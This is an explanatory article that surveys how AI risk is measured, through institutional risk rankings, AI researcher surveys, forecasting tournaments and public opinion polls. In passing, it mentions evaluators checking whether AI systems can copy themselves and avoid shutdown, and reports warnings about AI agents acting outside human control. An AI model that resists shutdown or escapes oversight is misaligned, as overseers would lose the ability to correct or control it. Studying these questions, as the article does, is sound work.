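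The earlier rank reflects a modest gap in scores. In 2024 the United Nations calculated an average preparedness score of 4.1 for AI, compared with 4.3 across all risks. Climate inaction had the highest score, 4.8, and space-based events the lowest, 3.6. Respondents thought institutions were weak mainly at identifying AI risks, where they scored 4.2, half a point below their average for all risks. Their scores for reducing AI risks or limiting the damage were within a tenth of a point of the average. Unidentified risks are hard to prepare for, which may be why respondents are uneasy about AI before they can point to much harm from it.

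However, a risk can rank low for preparedness without ranking high for importance. Space-based events came last for both in 2024. AI's 24th place means respondents doubted the institutions, and many were probably thinking of the institutions' general weakness. allAfrica quotes António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, as writing that respondents considered the institutions expected to respond "less able to act" than two years before.

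### Company filings, and the fear of a crash

Annual reports also record what companies worry about. In the United States, securities rules require listed companies to describe the material factors that make an investment in them risky, and anyone can count how many mention AI. This count measures something different from a survey answer, because shareholders may sue a company that omits a risk which later causes a loss, while an unnecessary paragraph does the company almost no harm. Lawyers therefore have good reason to add AI and little reason to remove it. The paragraph usually gives no probability or date, and the risk it describes may be that a competitor will make better use of AI. A rising count would show that more companies consider AI material to their business, but they could do so without expecting an accident.

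Surveys of investors and central banks raise another difficulty, because "AI risk" can mean a fall in the price of AI companies' shares. Investors who fear an AI bubble think that companies have spent too much on a technology that may not earn the money back, whereas people who fear AI systems usually worry that the systems will make harmful mistakes, serve criminals or escape human control. The two fears can move in opposite directions. If progress in AI stopped, for example, share prices might collapse while the fear of losing control over AI receded. Some risks belong to both kinds, such as a crash that begins when many automated trading systems sell at once.

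The World Economic Forum lists AI separately from the bursting of an asset bubble, which covers any kind of asset and ranked 18th on its two-year list, 12 places above AI. AXA's experts also had a separate entry for financial stability, which Ipsos lists in eighth place. The boundary is less clear in Allianz Commercial's survey. Michael Bruch, who leads risk consulting at Allianz Commercial, said in his comments on AI's second place that many people wonder whether there is an AI bubble, and that the large technology companies have yet to show that their investments will pay off. A respondent with that worry could have chosen either AI or the separate category for economic and market developments. Some of the 32 per cent who chose AI may therefore have done so because they doubt the technology will be profitable.

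### What insurers gain from reporting new risks

Two of these rankings come from companies that sell protection against risk and so have an interest in the result. A manager who reads that AI is now the second-largest business risk may buy more cover or pay for advice. Allianz Commercial's article on the ranking quotes the company's own heads of risk consulting and cyber risk consulting, and recommends better governance and risk management. A striking change in the ranking also brings an insurer more publicity than no change would.

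The usual reply is that insurers also pay the claims, so they lose money more directly than most other organisations when they misjudge a risk. An insurer that exaggerates a danger will charge too much and lose customers to competitors, and one that underestimates it will lose money on claims.

That discipline applies much less to a published ranking than to premiums. A respondent who ticks "Artificial intelligence" on a questionnaire loses nothing if the answer is wrong, and neither AXA nor Allianz Commercial uses those answers to set the price of a policy. An insurer can also exclude a danger from its policies, so that it pays nothing if the danger turns out to be real. The prices insurers charge for AI cover, and the AI losses they refuse to cover, would be better evidence of what they believe.

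Commercial interest is a weak explanation for the sudden rise in 2026. Insurers could have profited from fear of AI at any time after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, yet AI ranked only 12th in Allianz Commercial's 2024 edition and tenth in 2025. Many of the respondents are customers, who would pay for any extra cover. The public's answers in AXA's survey moved the same way as the experts', and so did those of the UN's panel, although the UN sells no insurance.

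The UN's interest is different because it exists to organise cooperation between governments, which its reports conclude is the best response to global risks. That could influence which findings it emphasises, but it gives the UN no reason to favour AI over war or pandemics. The agreement between these organisations makes it unlikely that any one of them invented AI's rise in the rankings. It is weaker evidence that AI has become more dangerous, because their respondents follow much of the same news and may be reacting to it.

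### AI's rank in each survey

A high rank in the table means greater concern, except in the last row, where a rank near the bottom means respondents consider institutions poorly prepared. The UN groups AI with other frontier technologies, and AXA groups it with big data.

| Survey | Panel | Question | Horizon | AI's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXA and Ipsos, 2026 | Experts, mostly AXA staff in 2025 | Top five risks by potential impact on society | 5 to 10 years | 1st of 20 (4th of 25 in 2025) |
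| AXA and Ipsos, 2026 | General public | Top five risks by potential impact on society | 5 to 10 years | 2nd of 20 (7th of 25 in 2025) |
| Allianz Commercial, 2026 | 3,338 customers, brokers, underwriters and other risk specialists | Up to three most important risks for an industry | Coming year | 2nd (10th in 2025) |
| World Economic Forum, 2026 | 1,302 people from business, academia, government and civil society | The one risk most likely to cause a global crisis | 2026 | 8th of 33 |
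| World Economic Forum, 2026 | The 1,105 of them who rated severity | Severity from 1 to 7 | 2 years | 30th of 33 |
| World Economic Forum, 2026 | The same 1,105 | Severity from 1 to 7 | 10 years | 5th of 33 |
| United Nations, 2024 | More than 1,100 people from government, business, civil society and academia | Importance (likelihood and severity combined) | None given | 17th of 28 |
| United Nations, 2026 | 1,300 people from similar groups and the UN system | Preparedness of multilateral institutions | Present | 24th of 28 (21st in 2024) |

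## Probability estimates from AI researchers and forecasters

None of these rankings gives the probability that AI will do serious damage. AXA's experts put AI ahead of climate change in 2026, but they may have thought an AI disaster was probable, or just more likely than the other risks on the list. Telling these apart requires asking experts for a percentage.

Percentages let readers compare risks. In a 2022 tournament, practised forecasters gave a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 a 4 per cent chance and an AI catastrophe about 2 per cent. Readers can also check percentages against events. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 10 per cent chance of happening by next year, about ten should happen. This check works only for near-term events, and the best-known estimates for AI run to 2100 or have no date.

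### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

Many of the figures quoted in public debate come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. In October 2023 the team emailed every such researcher whose address it could find, offered $50 for taking part, and received answers from 15 per cent. The invitation described the topic only vaguely so that people worried about AI would not be especially likely to reply.

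In answer to one question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent.

About 68 per cent of these researchers thought that machines able to outperform people at every task would be more likely to turn out well for humanity than badly, but almost half of that group still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or more. More than half of those asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Many also worried about more familiar dangers, with 86 per cent saying that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years.

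The extinction estimates hardly changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The median stayed at 5 per cent and the mean rose from 15.7 to 16.2 per cent. Over the same period, the year by which the researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047. The extinction question had no deadline, so expecting powerful AI sooner gave them little reason by itself to change their answers.

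### How wording, averages and response rates change the figure

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. They also asked a more general question about the long-run effects of advanced AI.

| Outcome in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
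| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Long-run impact is extremely bad, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

A journalist could accurately report 5, 10, 16 or 19 per cent. In the second row, researchers gave a higher probability to extinction through loss of control of AI than to extinction from AI advances in general. These estimates are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Naming a mechanism may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

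The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 per cent. Their median is 5 and their mean is 16.3, close to the real results. Without the 80 per cent answer, the mean falls to 9.2 and the median stays at 5. The median therefore describes a typical researcher better, but neither figure shows how widely the answers differ.

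Questions about dates were even more sensitive to wording. Researchers asked for the year by which human-level AI would have an even chance of arriving put it 17 years away, while those asked for its probability by particular years gave answers that implied 34. In another study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on whether the question included examples of very unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, but they too may choose 5 per cent as a convenient way to say "small but not zero".

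Another doubt is that the 85 per cent who didn't reply may have thought differently. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to answer because of how the survey framed its subject. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, Katja Grace replies that respondents who had given the subject little or no previous thought had the same 5 per cent median as everyone else. Only 10.3 per cent of respondents said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines was a particular interest. Even if all of them gave high estimates, removing them would shift the median to about the present 45th percentile, where the answer is still 5 per cent. A few activists are therefore unlikely to have produced the result, but these figures don't show what the non-respondents believe.

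A more strongly self-selected sample can give a very different figure. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard University answered an adapted version of the first question in the table. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5 per cent, three times the researchers' figure. Some of the difference may come from the changes to the wording and from the two years of AI progress between the surveys.

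*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) is the newest large survey of researchers, with more than 4,000 respondents. When they described their worries in their own words, about 3 per cent named existential risk. Karanam, a member of the team, wrote in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the survey "suggests not". But an open question shows which worries come to mind first, and a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent may still think first of false information or lost jobs. The survey's result and AI Impacts' could therefore both be correct, although AI Impacts puts the newer survey's response rate at only 4 per cent.

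### The 2022 forecasting tournament

AI researchers know the technology, but most have no particular practice in forecasting. From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a research organisation, brought specialists together with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. The 169 participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, gives these medians for AI:

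| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of catastrophe was almost six times the superforecasters' for 2100 and 35 times theirs for 2030, but both groups thought almost all of the risk lay after 2030. The experts' medians came from only about 30 people, so a few different participants could have changed them noticeably.

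Prizes could not depend on what happened by 2100, so the institute rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. The participants who did this best tended to give lower risks. The top-scoring fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave a median of 3 per cent for catastrophe by 2100. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters are a small group who often discuss forecasts with each other. They may have scored well because they knew their colleagues' opinions, so their scores may not show how well they predict the future.

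Participants also said how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the dangers. Both groups gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe more likely. Hadshar suggests that they thought work on AI risk was underfunded. An expert panel may therefore rank AI as the top priority without believing that it is the most likely disaster.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2026

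The institute now asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public new questions every month through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The experts have more varied backgrounds than AI Impacts' respondents. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, including 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks.

In May and June 2026, before individual AI researchers issued their public warnings in September, LEAP asked experts and superforecasters how likely AI was to cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. Such an event would be serious but far short of a global catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median estimate of 62 per cent among experts and 70 per cent among superforecasters. The superforecasters had been less worried than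 the experts in the tournament, but here they were slightly more worried. They most often expected the harm to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

Both groups thought that such an event, if it happens at all, had a 25 per cent chance of coming by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2035. Multiplying those figures by the experts' 62 per cent gives roughly a 16 per cent chance by 2031 and 31 per cent by 2035. This is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions, but it agrees with what the World Economic Forum and United Nations panels seemed to expect. Experts can consider serious AI harm fairly unlikely in the next few years and still think it more likely than not in the long run. Based on these forecasts, we would expect little recorded harm in 2026.

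LEAP also asked its panellists about a catastrophe of the size used in the tournament, one that would kill more than 800 million people at today's population. They gave separate answers for a 2030 in which AI remained a capable assistant and a 2030 in which it matched or surpassed the best humans at mental and physical work.

| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
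|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even assuming rapid progress, these experts gave a lower chance for 2100 than the tournament's AI experts gave without that assumption. The panels contain different people, so the comparison shows how much the choice of specialists affects the result, not that specialists have become less worried.

The public panel gave the smaller harm event a 35 per cent chance, well below the experts' estimate, even though the public had been less optimistic about AI in general. In the previous wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 42 per cent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5 per cent of experts. People may dislike what AI will do to schools, jobs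 and friendships without expecting it to bring down a power grid.

LEAP's first report presented panellists' forecasts of how their colleagues would later vote on three progress scenarios as probabilities of the scenarios themselves. A panellist might be sure that 30 per cent of the panel would choose "rapid progress" while believing that progress would be slow. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report and its post *Introducing LEAP* after readers pointed out the mistake, according to the comments under the post.

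### What eight weeks of argument settled

The tournament did not explain why informed people disagreed so much. In April and May 2023, a team at the institute tried to find out by bringing together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues (2024) describe the project in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*. Participants read, held video calls and debated in writing over eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. The team defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over the project, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause one by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent.

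The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. Different expectations about the next few years don't explain much of it either. The participants looked for cruxes, events observable by about 2030 that would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer could be expected to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5 per cent.

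An example shows why a good crux achieves so little. Suppose a concerned participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent and the chance of some reassuring event at 20 per cent. Her estimate falls to 6.2 per cent if the event happens and rises to 29.7 if it doesn't. Weighted by their chances, these two figures must average 25, or she should have changed her estimate already. A sceptic who starts at 1 per cent and gives an alarming event the same 20 per cent chance might fall to 0.4 per cent if it didn't happen. If it did, the sceptic's estimate might more than triple, to 3.4 per cent, but it would still be far below hers.

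The two sides also wanted different evidence. Sceptics said they would respond to real demonstrations, such as AI systems seeking power in harmful ways or the development of new lethal technologies. The concerned participants cared more about whether researchers were learning to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and would also be reassured if years passed without AI developing dangerous abilities. Commonly discussed questions, such as AI's near-term effect on the economy, would have changed few minds on either side.

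Both groups expected AI to surpass people at most economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 per cent among the sceptics and 88 per cent among the concerned participants. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. For a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the concerned group's estimate was 40 per cent and the sceptics' was 30 per cent, so much of the disagreement was about speed. The sceptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned participants thought of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

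The sceptics took the risk seriously despite their low estimates. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought governments should respond to a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity as they would to a 25 per cent chance.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have known answers. Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more.

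| What happened | Chance superforecasters gave it | Chance experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The groups' errors varied by technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate across all 38 questions.

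The tournament's results and a later measurement by METR suggest that forecasters have repeatedly expected AI to improve too slowly. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. Their median was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. In mathematics, the researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey gave AI a 50 per cent chance of being able to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by about 2050. Two years later, experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave it a 60 per cent chance of helping to solve one of those problems by 2040. Helping with a proof is easier than producing one, which may account for some of the difference.

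The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on risk in 2100, so the superforecasters' short-term errors don't show that they were also wrong about catastrophe. The correlation may be weak partly because many of the 38 questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not occur. A simple rule of predicting no change did at least as well as the individual forecasters, but it would not help predict something unprecedented.

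Another reason is that a catastrophe would require more than capable AI. After the tournament, superforecasters and AI experts estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour fully would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts' from 2 to 6 per cent. So even if both groups were certain that such AI was coming, the superforecasters' estimate would still be a sixth of the experts'. The remaining disagreement is about what goals the AI would have, whether people could control it and whether it could kill everyone, which mathematics competitions cannot test.

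Forecasts about a specific danger may be easier to connect with evidence. In a separate Forecasting Research Institute study of biological risk, experts put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if language models reached certain abilities. These experts also underestimated what models could already do. An expert who learned that models already had such an ability would have a clear reason to raise the estimate, but would still have to judge by how much.

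### Whether such probabilities should inform policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should give these long-range numbers no weight. They describe three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count past cases, as an insurer does with accidents among similar drivers, but there are no past cases of human extinction by AI. The second is to use a theory, as astronomers do when they combine physics with data on thousands of small impacts to estimate how often a large asteroid strikes, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and society will develop. The third is personal judgement, and informed people's judgements in the tournament differed by a factor of 100 or more.

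A good record on other questions doesn't solve the problem, they argue, because it is almost no evidence of skill with very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, but one never gives an answer below 1 per cent. For an event with a one-in-a-million chance, the second forecaster overstates the chance ten-thousandfold. But the two differ on only about one question in a hundred, and the second forecaster's extra scoring penalty on those questions is tiny. With one standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably which forecaster was better.

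Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about catastrophe may be drawn to forecasting. One common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to choose a higher number. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that forecasters might have reasons to underestimate too, but they leave those aside because they think the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to restrict AI. They do accept forecasts of measurable progress, where a forecaster can build a track record.

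Hickman (2024), in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, replies that probabilities make people accountable, because others can record who predicts AI progress well, and that they complement scenarios and qualitative judgements. AI Impacts argues that a government that restricts a technology, or leaves it alone, has already guessed how dangerous it is, and that an explicit guess from thousands of informed people is often better than an unstated one from whoever is in charge. The survey also disproved the claim, which had reassured many people, that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction. That finding barely depends on whether the median should have been 3 or 8 per cent.

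In a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, one reader objected that if the risk is too uncertain to justify restrictions, it is also too uncertain to support the essay's claim that restrictions are unnecessary and probably harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer depends on who they think bears the burden of proof. Better forecasting would not resolve their disagreement with someone who thinks a company should demonstrate safety before releasing a powerful system.

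Their argument is strongest against treating 2 per cent and 12 per cent as measurements, or using either in a cost-benefit calculation as if it came from accident records. It is much weaker against LEAP's forecasts for 2031, which can soon be checked. Their advice to trust forecasting specialists over AI experts, if one must trust either, is also less well supported now than when they wrote, because the superforecasters did worse on the tournament's AI questions and no better overall.

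Records of harm cannot replace these estimates. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal considers extrapolating from the deaths that AI has caused so far. There are too few for a reliable trend, and any result would probably make extinction look extremely unlikely. The result would also describe only existing AI systems, while the dispute is about systems that nobody has built yet.

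## Public opinion polls

Pollsters usually ask people how they feel about AI or whether they expect it to do more harm than good. They seldom ask for percentages like those that researchers and forecasters give. In the United States, the answers lean negative whatever the question, but the wording can make the lean look slight or overwhelming. Two large surveys published in the same week of September 2026 differed on whether opinion across the rest of the world leans positive or negative.

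### How a middle answer changes the result

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, published by Our World in Data, Roser (2026) compared five American polls from 2026. In all five, more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one, but the margins differed widely.

In June, the Pew Research Center in Washington asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. It found that 52 per cent were more concerned, 9 per cent were more excited, and 37 per cent were equally both. In March, Quinnipiac University in Connecticut asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, with no middle answer; 55 per cent expected more harm and 34 per cent more good. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones by nearly six to one in Pew's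 poll, but by only 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's.

The two polls differ mainly in their positive shares, which are 25 points apart. The three-point gap between the negative shares could be chance, since Pew Research Center (2026) gives a margin of error of 1.8 points for its poll and Quinnipiac's smaller sample has a wider one. If the two questions measured the same attitude, about two-thirds of Pew's middle group would say, when pressed, that AI will do more good than harm, and very few would say the opposite. The questions are not quite equivalent, because a person can be more concerned than excited about something she expects to be useful on balance. Even so, Pew's 9 per cent is a poor estimate of how many Americans think AI will do more good than harm.

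A March 2026 NBC News poll of registered voters got nearly the same result as Quinnipiac's on whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits. Smith (2026), in *Poll: Majority of voters say risks of AI outweigh the benefits*, reports that 57 per cent thought the risks were greater and 34 per cent thought the benefits were. Negative feelings about AI were reported by 46 per cent, positive feelings by 26 per cent and neither by 28 per cent. So some voters who thought the benefits were greater did not feel positive about AI.

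Most people do not hold extreme opinions about AI. In an October Ipsos poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 17 per cent of respondents called it "extremely bad" for society and 2 per cent called it "extremely good".

### Who answers the questions

Roser included only probability samples, in which the pollster recruits people at random. Quinnipiac dials randomly generated phone numbers, and the other four pollsters use panels recruited mostly by writing to random addresses. Roser left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join. To show how they can go wrong, he cites an opt-in poll in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its random panel, 3 per cent agreed.

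Random answers matter most when the opinion being measured is rare. Suppose 5 per cent of a panel answers at random, and half of them choose "yes". If 52 per cent of the careful respondents say yes, the poll still shows 52 per cent. If only 2.5 per cent of them say yes, the poll shows almost 5 per cent, nearly double the true figure. An opt-in poll that is roughly right about general concern can therefore greatly overstate how many people hold an extreme view of AI.

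A random sample does nothing to correct a badly worded question, and the wording is a particular difficulty in polls about human extinction.

### What "concerned" means in a question about extinction

In September 2026, after widely reported warnings about AI agents acting outside human control, Quinnipiac asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 per cent were very concerned (38 per cent) or somewhat concerned (35 per cent), while 25 per cent were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

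Three people could truthfully answer "very concerned" while holding different beliefs. One thinks AI will probably kill everyone. Another puts the chance at 1 per cent and considers that risk far too high, as some of the sceptics did in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate project. A third has never thought about the chance and is reacting to how terrible extinction would be. The question also gives no time frame, and it asks about a possible threat to survival, which need not end in extinction. The 73 per cent figure shows that most Americans take the idea seriously enough to say it worries them, but it doesn't measure how likely they think it is.

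The American magazine The Argument asked about the likelihood of human extinction from AI. Of the 3,008 registered voters it polled between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27 per cent said it was likely, according to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. This result is compatible with Quinnipiac's, because a typical respondent in AI Impacts' survey of researchers, who put the risk at 5 per cent, could reasonably have told Quinnipiac that it was concerning and The Argument that it was unlikely.

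But 27 per cent is surprisingly high, given that the public's median on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel was only 35 per cent for a far smaller AI disaster by 2050. The results do not strictly conflict, because a quarter of the public could still have answered above 50 per cent with that median. They would be easier to reconcile if some of The Argument's respondents used "likely" to mean "a real possibility". Asking the same people for both a word and a number would show whether they use it that way.

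Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two per cent chose misuse by humans and 33 per cent chose autonomous agents. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about misuse, but the figures show how many people were more worried about it, not how much more worried they were. The 52 per cent would include both a respondent who was extremely worried about both threats but slightly more about misuse, and one who thinks autonomous agents are harmless.

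### Widespread concern, low salience

Only 6 per cent of The Argument's respondents named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of respondents thought AI would probably end humanity but did not name it, and about 2 per cent, or some 60 people, thought so and did name it. So about 7 per cent of those who expected extinction put AI among their top two issues, compared with 5 or 6 per cent of everyone else. These figures are approximate because of rounding, but expecting extinction seems to have had almost no connection with treating AI as a political priority.

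One explanation is that many of the 27 per cent do not hold the belief firmly. People will answer a pollster's question about a subject they have never considered, and their answer may have no influence on how they vote or what they worry about. Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs suggest instead that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. Voters may also expect extinction in the distant future, or think that politicians can do nothing about it. Smith reports that voters trust neither party to handle AI, and if both parties seem equally poor on an issue, it does little to help voters choose between them.

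The question's format also lowers the figure. Voters can choose only two of the country's problems, so one who ranks AI third is counted the same as one who never thinks about it. AXA's public respondents, who could name five future risks, ranked AI second. Asking about future risks also encourages people to think of new technology rather than their current troubles, which are what come to mind when they are asked what matters most now.

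Other polls suggest that many of these voters want something done about AI, although the headline of Jain's article says they "don't care". In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 63 per cent said in February that AI was advancing too quickly. An Associated Press and NORC poll in October put the figure at 64 per cent, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). However, respondents can support a safety rule in a poll without giving anything up, and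 none of these questions asked them to weigh AI against other issues that need attention or money.

The importance voters give an issue can change much faster than their opinion on it. Jain compares AI with abortion in the United States. Ending the constitutional right to abortion was already unpopular, but polls gave little sign of how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it in 2022. Yank-Jacobs fears that it would take a crisis to make AI as important to voters. The comparison shows that a latent concern can become powerful, but it is a single case, chosen because the change happened, and many worries that people report to pollsters never decide an election.

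### Harm to oneself, to workers and to society

American opinion looks milder or more severe depending on whose harm the question is about and how far ahead it looks.

| Who or what AI might harm | Period | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's day-to-day lives (Quinnipiac, September) | None given | 53% more harm than good | 34% more good than harm |
| The respondent personally (Pew, February) | 20 years | 31% negative | 23% positive |
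| Society (Pew, February) | 20 years | 40% negative | 16% positive |
| Jobs (Pew, June) | 20 years | 71% fewer jobs | 5% more jobs |
| Human survival (Quinnipiac, September) | None given | 73% concerned | 25% not concerned |

The second and third rows are the best comparison because Pew asked the same people the same question about themselves and about society. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones by eight points for themselves and by 24 points for society. Quinnipiac's result in the first row looks much more negative than Pew's in the second, although both concern personal life. Pew let respondents answer "equally positive and negative" or "not sure", and 46 per cent did so when asked about themselves, whereas 13 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion.

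British workers make the same distinction between themselves and others. In April 2026 the research company Opinium surveyed 2,000 adults for King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026). The survey found that 57 per cent of the public thought AI would destroy far more jobs than it created and cause widespread unemployment, but 55 per cent of workers were not worried about losing their own job to it. Both answers can be reasonable, because losing a fifth of all jobs to AI would be a disaster for the country, yet four in five workers would still be right to think they would keep theirs.

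In the same survey, 60 per cent thought AI had damaged other people's ability to think, but only 27 per cent thought it had damaged their own. Either many people have suffered this harm without noticing, or they overestimate it in others. Polling cannot establish which is true, so a high level of concern about society is weak evidence of how much harm individuals have experienced.

People answer much more favourably when asked directly about their experience. In Pew's February survey, 49 per cent of American adults used chatbots. Thirty per cent of all adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5 per cent said chatbots hurt it. That is about six in ten users who felt helped and one in ten who felt hurt. Most of the concern therefore does not seem to come from disappointed users. It could still come from other kinds of harm, such as a lost job or a leaked password, and 71 per cent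 of adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure.

Familiarity with AI does not seem to reassure young Americans. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, yet 48 per cent of those under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37 per cent of those aged 50 and over. By June, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 55 per cent of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited, about the same as people in their thirties and forties. People starting their careers have more years ahead in which AI could change their work, so a question about the next 20 years may matter more to them.

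In the King's College London survey, conducted by Opinium, 32 per cent of the British public said AI was mainly replacing workers at present, and 47 per cent said it would mainly be doing so in five years' time. As in the World Economic Forum's survey, people were more pessimistic about the future than about the present. Finding few job losses from AI in 2026 would therefore not contradict the 71 per cent in Pew's survey, most of whom may have been thinking of the 2030s and 2040s.

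### How the public differs from AI experts

Pew also put some of its questions to AI experts. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClean, 2025) reports that 56 per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. Among the experts, 47 per cent were more excited than concerned and 15 per cent were more concerned than excited. For the public, the figures were 11 and 51 per cent.

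The remaining 38 per cent in each group chose the middle answer or gave none, so experts were no more likely than the public to lean one way. Among those who did, about three-quarters of the experts were excited and more than four-fifths of the public were concerned. Pew asked the public this question in August 2024, so the comparison is more than two years old, and AI has changed a great deal since then.

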